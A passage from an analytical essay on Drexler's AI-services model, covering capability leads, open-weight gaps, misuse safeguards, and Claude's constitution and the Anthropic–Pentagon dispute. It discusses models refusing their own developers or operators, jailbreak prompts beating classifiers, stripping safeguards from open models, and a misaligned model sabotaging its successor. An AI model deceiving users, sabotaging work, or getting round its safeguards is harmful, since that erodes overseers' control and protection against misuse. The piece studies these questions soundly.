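Drexler meant his security services mainly for physical threats, and the same pattern may not hold there. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model of missiles fired at a warship. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. If the attacker fires 10 missiles and the defender fires 10 interceptors, one missile gets through on average. If each side fires 1,000, an average of 100 get through. The defender can't keep adding interceptors to make up for this, because they would get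 in each other's way, so the attacker gains as both sides grow. Drone swarms might eventually favour the defender, since drones can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

Drexler would give the defenders a large advantage in numbers. In this model, with three interceptors for every missile, only one missile in 1,000 would get through. Greater numbers are a much better answer to terrorism than to war, because a government could easily outspend a criminal gang three to one, but two rival states can't both outspend each other.

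Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with germs to future work. The clearest difference from software is the speed of repair. A company can copy a patch to a million computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured, distributed and given to people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists designed one vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but regulators did not authorise it until almost a year later. Services that designed it instantly would have saved only those few days, unless they also speeded up the other steps.

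Delay is harmful because infections multiply. An outbreak that starts with 100 people and doubles every five days would reach about 410,000 people after 60 days and about 105 million after 100 days. If masks and cleaner indoor air slowed the doubling to every ten days, it would reach only about 102,000 people after 100 days.

Measures like these can also work against germs that nobody has yet identified. There may be a vast number of possible germs, but they have only a few ways into the body, and a good mask or air filter works against many of the airborne ones. A country could therefore prepare before it knew which germ it would face. It would have to make and store the equipment in advance, though, because factories can't produce masks for a whole population in a week. Attackers face physical delays too, since they need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. AI services will favour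 attack in biology if they remove the attackers' delays sooner than the defenders'.

### What would settle the question

For software, the most useful measurement would be the share of flaws that defenders can find. Two teams could search the same program without sharing results. Suppose one finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The first team has found 60% of the second team's flaws. If the searches were independent, it has probably found about 60% of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 100. Teams using similar AI would find more of the same flaws and overestimate the share they had found, so they should use models from different companies. Investigators could also record how many break-ins exploited flaws that defenders already knew about. If most did, money would be better spent on repairs than on better tools for finding flaws.

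If the new cryptographic standards withstand attacks by many independent groups using several generations of AI models, people will have better reason to trust them than they ever had to trust the old ones. If each generation weakens another standard, security will depend on whether organisations can replace their cryptography faster than AI breaks it. Large banks and government departments could time a practice replacement now to learn how long it would take them.

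For weapons, armed forces could run trials with larger and larger drone swarms on both sides and count how many attacking drones get through. If that number rose and then fell as the swarms grew, it would support Drexler's hopes for physical defence, but if it kept rising, safety would depend on having more drones than the enemy.

Defences against biological attack need to be rehearsed. A government could use a harmless stand-in for an unfamiliar germ and measure how long it takes to detect the stand-in, make protective equipment and deliver that equipment to most of the population. It could then compare that time with how fast a real germ might spread. Protection that stopped all spread after 30 days would have limited the outbreak above to about 6,400 people.

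## How large a lead one holder of services can gain

A defence that works against an equal may fail against someone whose services are far ahead, and Drexler's deterrence argument may fail in that case too. Drexler discusses how such a lead might arise in about a page, in section 34 of the 2019 report.

Many independent groups could continue doing AI research after automating it, but automation also gives an advantage to whoever has the best private tools and the most resources. If those tools improved quickly and their owners kept them private, wide gaps could open between competing groups, and the leader could end up with most of the strong capabilities.

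Drexler treats who owns the services as largely separate from how the work is divided into tasks. One company could therefore come to own every AI service in the world while each service remained limited to a bounded task, such as translation. He doesn't say whether that would be better or worse than having many owners. A single owner might be easier to control, but organisations with complementary capabilities would depend on one another and could insist on seeing one another's work. He gives no figures for how wide the gaps between owners might become.

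### What six months is worth

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader has about 1.4 times as much as the rival. If it has doubled every month for the past six months, the same six-month lead gives the leader 64 times as much. In general, a leader who is *L* months ahead has 2^(*L*/*D*) times the rival's capability, where *D* is the doubling time in months.

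| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

"Capability" here has to be something one can count, such as how many research problems a service can solve in a day. A test score is unsuitable because nobody knows whether a service that scores 160 is twice as capable as one that scores 150.

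To have a superpower over nine equal rivals, all six months behind, the leader would need more than nine times as much capability as each of them. Capability would have to double about every eight weeks or faster. The advantage would be temporary. If growth then slowed to one doubling a year, the rivals would go through the same fast period, and six months later the leader would be back to 1.4 times the capability of each rival. The danger is that the leader might do something irreversible in the meantime, such as destroying the rivals' weapons.

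The example assumes that the delay stays at six months, but it could shrink or grow. Researchers publish their ideas and change jobs, and a rival can train its own model on the leader's model's answers, all of which could shorten the delay. Theft could end it almost overnight, because a trained model is a set of files, although the thief would need enough computers to run it. A rival with too few computers might never be able to repeat the leader's progress.

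Computing power also limits how quickly the leader can pull away. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a simple model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

A laboratory with 64 times the labour, including work done by AI, but no more computing power would progress only about ten times as fast, because it would have far more ideas than it could test. That is still a large gain, but the shortage of computing power makes a long run of monthly doublings less likely unless the supply of computers grows too. A rival with the same labour as the leader but half the computing power would progress about 73% as fast.

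AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, though this doesn't mean that research is moving eight times as fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is below half, after accounting for the extra computing power that a company would want to add if its researchers worked faster.

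Outsiders can't easily settle this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company that thinks its methods would help its competitors has good commercial reasons to hide them. But a wide gap can open only with this kind of secrecy (section 34), which also keeps everyone else from knowing whether a gap has opened.

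### Whether leads last

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one group would get far ahead. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he compared fears about AI with Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would take over each industry and these monopolists would then merge into a few firms that ran everything. Economists have since studied why firms are as large as they are. A firm tends to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or if a contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise it usually does better to buy from a specialist, which keeps firms smaller.

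Hanson expected software to follow similar patterns. He had argued before that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning it seldom comes in steps big enough to put one group far ahead. He read Drexler as arguing, similarly, that many separate firms could divide tasks among themselves. In his view, Drexler's critics expected one big service to handle many tasks because bundling them would be more efficient, and they gave too little weight to the history of business and software.

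The critics have been more accurate about tasks so far, since a few companies sell general models that can do many things. Hanson has been more accurate about innovation. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year.

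Reasoning models were something of a jump in capability, but OpenAI didn't keep the advantage to itself for long. Four months after it released its first one, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that could also reason. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer, was smallest around that time.

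Hanson suggested that anyone worried about large AI firms should first remove the policies that favour them, such as regulation with high fixed costs. This is useful advice for a government considering audits or licences, which small companies would find harder to afford. But one firm can be far ahead even in an industry with many firms. A reader of Hanson's essay also objected that managers expand their firms to gain power, even when a larger firm is less efficient. That motive could be especially strong in an industry whose product helps people gain power.

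Peter McCluskey was more concerned about who would be first. If powerful AI needed expensive hardware, he would expect large and fairly cautious institutions to build it. But Drexler's estimate of the power of existing supercomputers suggested that many others could build it too, and a poorly funded start-up or a lone hacker might be more willing to gamble on an AGI agent. Large companies lead in 2026, as McCluskey hoped, but their lead only delays the risk if a hacker can download a similar model a few months later.

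Hardware could also make a lead last much longer. The critic who warned that services could create an oligarchy imagined the United States inventing much better hardware for neural networks and classifying it as secret. American services would then improve faster than everyone else's, and even if the software leaked, no other country would have the machines to run it.

Secrecy is the least plausible part of this story. To gain a large advantage from a new chip, a country would have to make many of them and supply the electricity to run them, and foreign spies would look for both. But the lead could last even without secrecy, because a rival that knew all about the chip could still need years to build a factory for it. China has a weaker version of this problem today. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions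 in the supply of chips. Stewart also cites trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, so rivals can get hardware too, but slowly and at great expense.

The same critic raised another objection, which would apply even if nobody had a lead. Suppose every great power's planning services predicted that whoever struck first was certain to win. If the powers were equally strong, each would then have a reason to strike before the others. The critic thought the only way to avoid this might be for someone to dominate the world to prevent anyone else from doing so.

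Whether a first strike would succeed depends on what the victim could still do afterwards. Today a nuclear power can hide submarines at sea and retaliate even if an attack destroys everything on land. A service that could find all the submarines at once would remove that protection, and an attacker might need the service for only one day. Governments should therefore watch for a few such capabilities, as well as for anyone gaining a general lead.

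### The gaps in 2026

The leading American companies have similarly capable models. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Three points is less than three months of progress at the recent rate. Anthropic moved ahead in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, but about a week later Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Judging by public products, no company is near a monopoly. However, close rivals have more reason to skip precautions than rivals that are far apart, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

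The gap between countries is wider. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Stanford's AI Index seems to give a different result, putting the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart (Caixin Global, 2026).

These two findings may be compatible. On Epoch AI's index, a gap of 8 points is only about 5% of the top score but nearly seven months of progress. The gap in months is easier to interpret, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. A seven-month lead would give the United States 1.5 times China's capability if capability doubled yearly, but 128 times if it doubled monthly. The present gap is therefore reassuring about monopoly only while progress stays fairly slow.

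For misuse by criminals and small groups, the gap between closed and open-weight models matters more. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. This method favors open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the older closed model is clearly better, after allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the gap grew to six months.

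The true delay may be longer still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and put the delay at four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones.

In hacking, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October, Mantell and Stewart report. That model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index, while Claude Mythos Preview, the model used in Project Glasswing, scored 165. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, but by October anyone could download a model almost as good at hacking as one that Anthropic had kept from the public that spring. People can also remove the safeguards from open models, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026)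 notes.

GLM-5.3 can also exploit the delay between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model took fixes that were public but had not yet reached Firefox users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Closed models' six-month lead hardly matters for this kind of attack, because an attacker who can read the fix doesn't have to find the flaw.

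The same short delay makes it hard for any company to monopolise AI services. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do much of the coding and agentic work that drove Anthropic's growth. A customer who dislikes a closed supplier's terms, or a criminal whose account the supplier has closed, can therefore switch to an open model that no supplier can take away.

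Published scores also leave out the models that companies keep for themselves. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, used a chart from METR to compare the models available to Anthropic's staff with those available to the public between late February and late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points on Anthropic's own version of the index. If those points are worth about as much as Epoch AI's, the staff had a lead of roughly four months.

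This gap comes on top of the four to seven months between closed and open-weight models, which suggests that Anthropic's staff may be eight to eleven months ahead of anyone who relies on downloaded models. That lead would give them less than twice the capability if capability doubles every year, but at least 256 times as much if it doubles every month.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between private and public models to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that preparing a model for the public slows research, and that the company that reaches superintelligence first may expect to earn far more than it could from selling today's models. He proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had that model for at least 90 days.

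This would make it harder for a company to pull far ahead in secret, but it would also give more people access to strong models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some staff at both companies worry about that wider access. Patel replies that if a company can't trust its safeguards to control a model in public use, it certainly shouldn't let the model build a more powerful one.

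That is a good reply about misalignment, since a model that might deceive its users could also sabotage its successor. It is weaker about misuse, because a model that is safe with a company's own researchers can still be dangerous with a terrorist who repeatedly tries to get round its safeguards. Patel would allow companies time to build those safeguards first. Another option is to give several independent parties access, as Davidson and colleagues suggested for preventing coups. That would let outsiders scrutinize a secret lead without giving the model to everyone.

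### Ideas, chips and downloads

The causes of these gaps partly determine how long they last. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than extra computing power. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure.

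An algorithm is easier to hide than a data centre, which helps a company trying to get ahead unnoticed. It is also easier to take, because a researcher who changes jobs can bring the idea along, and the new employer may then need far fewer chips to catch up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a developer one year behind could match a model that took 10^26 operations to train, using between 2 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that several Chinese open-weight models from the winter of 2025–26 took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24, which is in that range.

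Copying an idea helps less when it works best at a large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which the same technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Access to chips therefore seems to limit who can lead more than it limits who can follow a few months later.

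The open-weight models closest to the frontier are mostly Chinese, and governments on both sides have begun to treat this as a problem. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called this reliance a security risk that would take years to undo. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

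A ban of that kind could protect government systems from a hidden flaw in a foreign model. It would not prevent misuse, since criminals would not be bound by federal contracting rules. It would also remove some of the competition that American suppliers now face, unless American open models replaced the Chinese ones. The American models would restrain suppliers in the same way, but criminals could download them just as easily.

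China has also proposed export controls, in an October 2026 draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of listed models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

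The distinction between deployment and access suits the services model, because a company that runs a model on its own machines can refuse a request or close an account, which it can't do once the customer has a copy. But the draft would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities only if officials used the licences to hold back new open-weight releases. If they did, foreign companies that now run Chinese models themselves would have to rent access from a Chinese supplier or turn to the few American companies at the frontier.

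Governments could try to avoid this trade-off by delaying only the most harmful capabilities, such as designing pathogens, and letting everything else spread. That would be fairly easy if each service were a separate system, as Drexler imagined. It is much harder with a general model, because the skills it uses to repair software also help it break into computers.

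## Whether services can refuse the people who direct them

A company that can't remove a dangerous skill from its model can still try to control which requests the model serves. Drexler calls the resources of AI services neutral in their applications, but this describes what services could do and doesn't imply that they must do it for everyone. A pharmacy's drugs are also neutral, since the same drug can cure or poison, but pharmacists ask for a prescription.

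### Four places to stop a request

Google DeepMind's strategy against misuse (Shah et al., 2025) starts with finding out whether a model needs special safeguards. The developer works out realistic ways that someone could use the model to do severe harm, tests the model for the skills this would take, and sets scores above which misuse becomes plausible. If the model reaches those scores, the developer adds safeguards and asks a separate team to defeat them. The developer gives the team advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because a real attacker might try much harder than the team.

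One safeguard is to restrict access. A company can reserve its most dangerous capabilities for vetted customers, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, and cut off customers who keep setting off alarms. It also has to keep thieves from copying the model, because anyone could use a stolen copy without restriction. Shah and colleagues want very few employees to be able to reach a model's trained parameters on their own. Engineers would train and test the model through interfaces that don't let them copy it. This would also make it harder for one executive to run a private copy.

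Developers can also train a model to decline harmful requests, although some prompts get around this training. Removing the dangerous skill would be more thorough, but Shah and colleagues report that this has proved technically difficult and might also damage useful skills.

Monitoring catches some of what training misses. A separate program can score each exchange for the likelihood of harm, sometimes by reading the model's internal activity, and staff can check samples by hand. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al.), published by Anthropic in early 2025, tested this kind of safeguard on a Claude model with 10,000 machine-written prompts meant to get round its training. Without extra protection, 86% of the prompts worked. Programs that screened both requests and answers cut this to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

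With a failure rate of 4.4%, someone who tried fifty times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. If the company closed the account after five failed attempts, the chance would fall to about 20%. So monitoring works much better when the company also controls access, though it would have to recognise the same person opening a new account.

Even a small rate of wrongful refusals affects many people, because nearly all requests are innocent. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. A safeguard that blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.4% of the others would block 95 harmful requests and about 40,000 innocent ones. If staff investigated every blocked request, they would find about one harmful request in every 420.

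The last chance to stop a harmful project is when it moves from the computer into the physical world. For example, many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same whichever AI system the customer used, including a stolen one. But they are only as effective as the least careful supplier's checks, and they don't help against crimes that need no physical supplies, such as stealing data.

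Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their tests show how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, and that estimating the overall risk from those results will take more research. Their strategy also enforces the developer's wishes, so it restrains customers and thieves but not the developer.

### A narrow view or independent judgment

Services make all of this harder, because a harmful project can be divided into requests that each look harmless.

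Drexler's bounds add to the difficulty. The flaw-finder receives code and returns a list of flaws, and nothing in the code shows whether a bank or a thief sent it. To judge the purpose, the service would need to know who the client was, what else the client had asked for, and what the client would probably do with the list. A service that had this information and decided for itself whether to help would have a wide view of the world and make decisions that depended on events long after its task was over, and Drexler's model was meant to do without such systems.

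Between these extremes, a service can check whether a client has permission without asking about the client's purpose. The flaw-finder could demand proof that the client owns the code, as a locksmith might ask for proof that a customer lives in the house. This would stop the thief, but it would also stop independent researchers who look for flaws in other people's software and report them. Anthropic's scan of open-source projects would have needed an exception.

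Refusing also takes less independence than intervening. A service that declines a request returns an explanation instead of a result, then stops. A system with the goal of preventing the client's crime would have reasons to go further, such as by lying to the client or sabotaging the work. A service can decline requests and still have a bounded task, even when deciding takes a lot of knowledge. Drexler's translator keeps to its task however much it knows, but he leaves open how many other tasks are like this. Deciding whom to help is a harder case than translation because the right answer depends on what people will do later.

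### Predicting what people would approve of

Section 22 of Drexler's report proposes making this judgment a service of its own, using machine learning to build models that predict which actions and events people would approve of. News, fiction, advice columns, court records and works of moral philosophy contain an enormous amount of evidence about how people judge one another. A public contest could add difficult cases by inviting people to fool the model. Other systems would consult the model before they acted. The model's own task would be bounded, because it would take in a description of an action and return a prediction.

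A model of human approval would sometimes be uncertain, but Drexler expects it to predict whether people would be concerned about an action more reliably than whether they would approve of it. A system could therefore consult a person whenever the model predicted concern and was uncertain about approval. For example, a service that plans traffic could reroute ambulances without consulting anyone, but would pause to consult a person before closing every road around the parliament. This could prevent misuse only if the person consulted were not the client.

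This solves part of the dilemma, because a system that only makes predictions now makes the broad judgment. But its predictions are only as accurate as the description it is given. Drexler wanted approval models mainly to guide and constrain the choices of AI systems, whose plans can be read, but a thief can keep his plan secret. Drexler says that approval models could assess consequences that a planner predicts and intends, but might miss those that nobody foresees. They would also miss anything the client intends but doesn't mention.

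Approval models should therefore be more effective with planning services than with flaw-finders. When a planning service writes a complete plan for seizing a capital city, an approval model can read all of it. A client could hide the aim, but would then get a less useful plan. This is encouraging because planning services are among the services that would most help an ambitious ruler.

It is much less clear whose approval the model should predict. Drexler concedes that the criteria may be simple for self-driving cars but "intractable for tasks that might have broad effects on human affairs". He says a model for general use would have to allow for the diversity of people's preferences and for how societies judge the preferences of others. Nearly everyone disapproves of robbing banks, but half a country might approve of a president who ignores a court. Approval models therefore look like a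 good safeguard against criminals but a poor one against rulers. A government that controls the newspapers also controls some of the evidence the model learns from. It could even train a model to predict the ruling party's approval, and that model would be working as intended.

### A model that should refuse its own maker

Anthropic has instead tried to train this kind of judgment into its general model, Claude. In January 2026 the company published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". It uses the document in training.

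One passage on seizures of power compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who might refuse to break antitrust law. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's site, quotes the passage and observes that Anthropic actively encourages such refusals rather than merely permitting them.

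This is an attempt to restore the check on a ruler that is lost when machines replace soldiers and officials. It would work differently from the human check because copies of one model tend to make the same decision. In the earlier example, a plot had a 67% chance of going undetected once obedient services had replaced 180 of its 200 officers. If those services were copies of a single model that was 90% likely to recognise the plot and refuse, the plotters' chance would fall to about 7%. It would return to 67% if the model failed to recognise the plot, since all 180 copies would then go along with it, or if the plotters could switch to a model that didn't refuse.

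Some evidence suggests that principles learned in one setting carry over to another. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, trained small add-ons for small open-weight models on stories and advice about difficult situations. These documents were written to follow Claude's constitution, and none contained a harmful request. In the main tests, when an attacker worked up to a harmful request over a long conversation, the best add-ons raised the share of attacks that the model resisted by about 30 percentage points. Written instructions at the start of a conversation did much less against these attacks, and in a separate test they lost their effect as the text grew longer.

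The add-ons also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused by 10 to 18 percentage points, on tests designed to expose such mistakes, and made it somewhat worse at coding and using other software. Lowet and Kurzeja could adjust an add-on's strength, so a company could use a stronger setting only for conversations that its monitors had flagged. These results don't show how a much larger model would respond to a president planning a coup.

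The constitution is also easy for Anthropic to change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is obviously too early to make amendments difficult, since the document is at best a second draft, but he points out that Anthropic doesn't address who is in charge of them. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the document as, in practice, a tool for alignment, not a binding statement of the company's beliefs or a source of legal liability. An executive who wanted to seize power could order a version of Claude trained without the passage telling it to refuse, instead of having to persuade Claude to help. The outside inspections that Davidson and colleagues proposed for finding hidden loyalties could also test whether Claude still refuses.

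Even with the passage in place, Anthropic concedes in the announcement *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to the document. Legitimacy is also hard to judge. A model might refuse a lawful government in an emergency, or help an unlawful one that told a convincing story. Anthropic has accepted this risk, along with a model that has much of the independence Drexler hoped services could do without. A model that only refuses to take part, like a conscientious objector, is far less dangerous than one that fights its owners, but an army could be in the middle of a battle when it discovers that its model will refuse.

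### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The US Defense Department cited that fear as part of its case against Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

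*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report in Defense News, gives both sides' arguments. Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, and he and President Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It said the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in business.

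Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the government's action unlawful retaliation. Lin also blocked Trump's ban on Anthropic across the government and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company.

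On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of this kind. Lin's ruling was still in effect then.

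Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

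Henderson's distinction is a good one, because an army can plan around a restriction it has read in a contract but not around a hidden flaw. The department's worry is also reasonable, because a trained refusal is less predictable than a contract. A model might mistake a permitted mission for a forbidden one, and the only way to find out is to test it on many missions beforehand.

Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the government of AI for long. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems. When several companies sell similar services, one company's refusal mostly delays the customer.

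### Who should set the limits

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its country fights. An essay in Lawfare questions Anthropic's authority to write a constitution, since constitutions normally limit rulers to protect the people they rule. Companies also have their own interests. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses contract records to show how closely the military works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A company that depends on such contracts may set only limits that don't put them at risk.

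Limits on domestic surveillance exist to restrain the government. A promise to use AI only lawfully protects citizens no better than the law does, and legislators wrote much of that law when no agency had enough staff to watch everyone. Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026), from the news agency PTI, notes that Anthropic wanted a person to remain in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike. A person in that position can still refuse an unlawful order.

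Courts can enforce limits, but only under existing law. The two American courts were deciding whether the government had misused its purchasing powers and punished a company for its views, not whether an army should let machines choose whom to kill. They were also slow. The 180-day period for removing Claude ended about three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

Such limits are best set by statute. If Congress wrote Anthropic's two restrictions into law, they would bind the government whichever company it bought from, and voters could hold somebody responsible for them. Companies could still set stricter terms if they did so openly and in advance. Trained refusals would then be a second line of defence against a leader who ignored the law or controlled the legislature.

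The European Union has gone further with legislation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the dispute could not have taken this form in Europe. But the EU's AI Act would not have settled it, because the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act does bind civilian authorities, and it bans some uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse because of the rating.

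The Act addresses misuse by customers by placing duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An official, voluntary code of practice for developers lists cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons among the risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

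The same duties apply to open-weight models above the threshold, but the developer can't control downloaded copies, so anyone assessing these models honestly has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards. Users may also do this by accident. Lowet and Kurzeja found that training models on material about careful work, with no moral content, made them easier to misuse.

The threshold may miss some of these models, since Epoch AI's estimates for several Chinese ones fall below it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable, and it will have to do so more often as training becomes more efficient. The remaining safeguards against criminals who run such models themselves are checks on physical supplies and the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

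If every company refused to help a government watch its citizens, the government could download an open-weight model a few months behind the best and train it not to refuse. Its citizens would then depend for protection on whoever still had to approve the government's orders or supply what it needed to carry them out.
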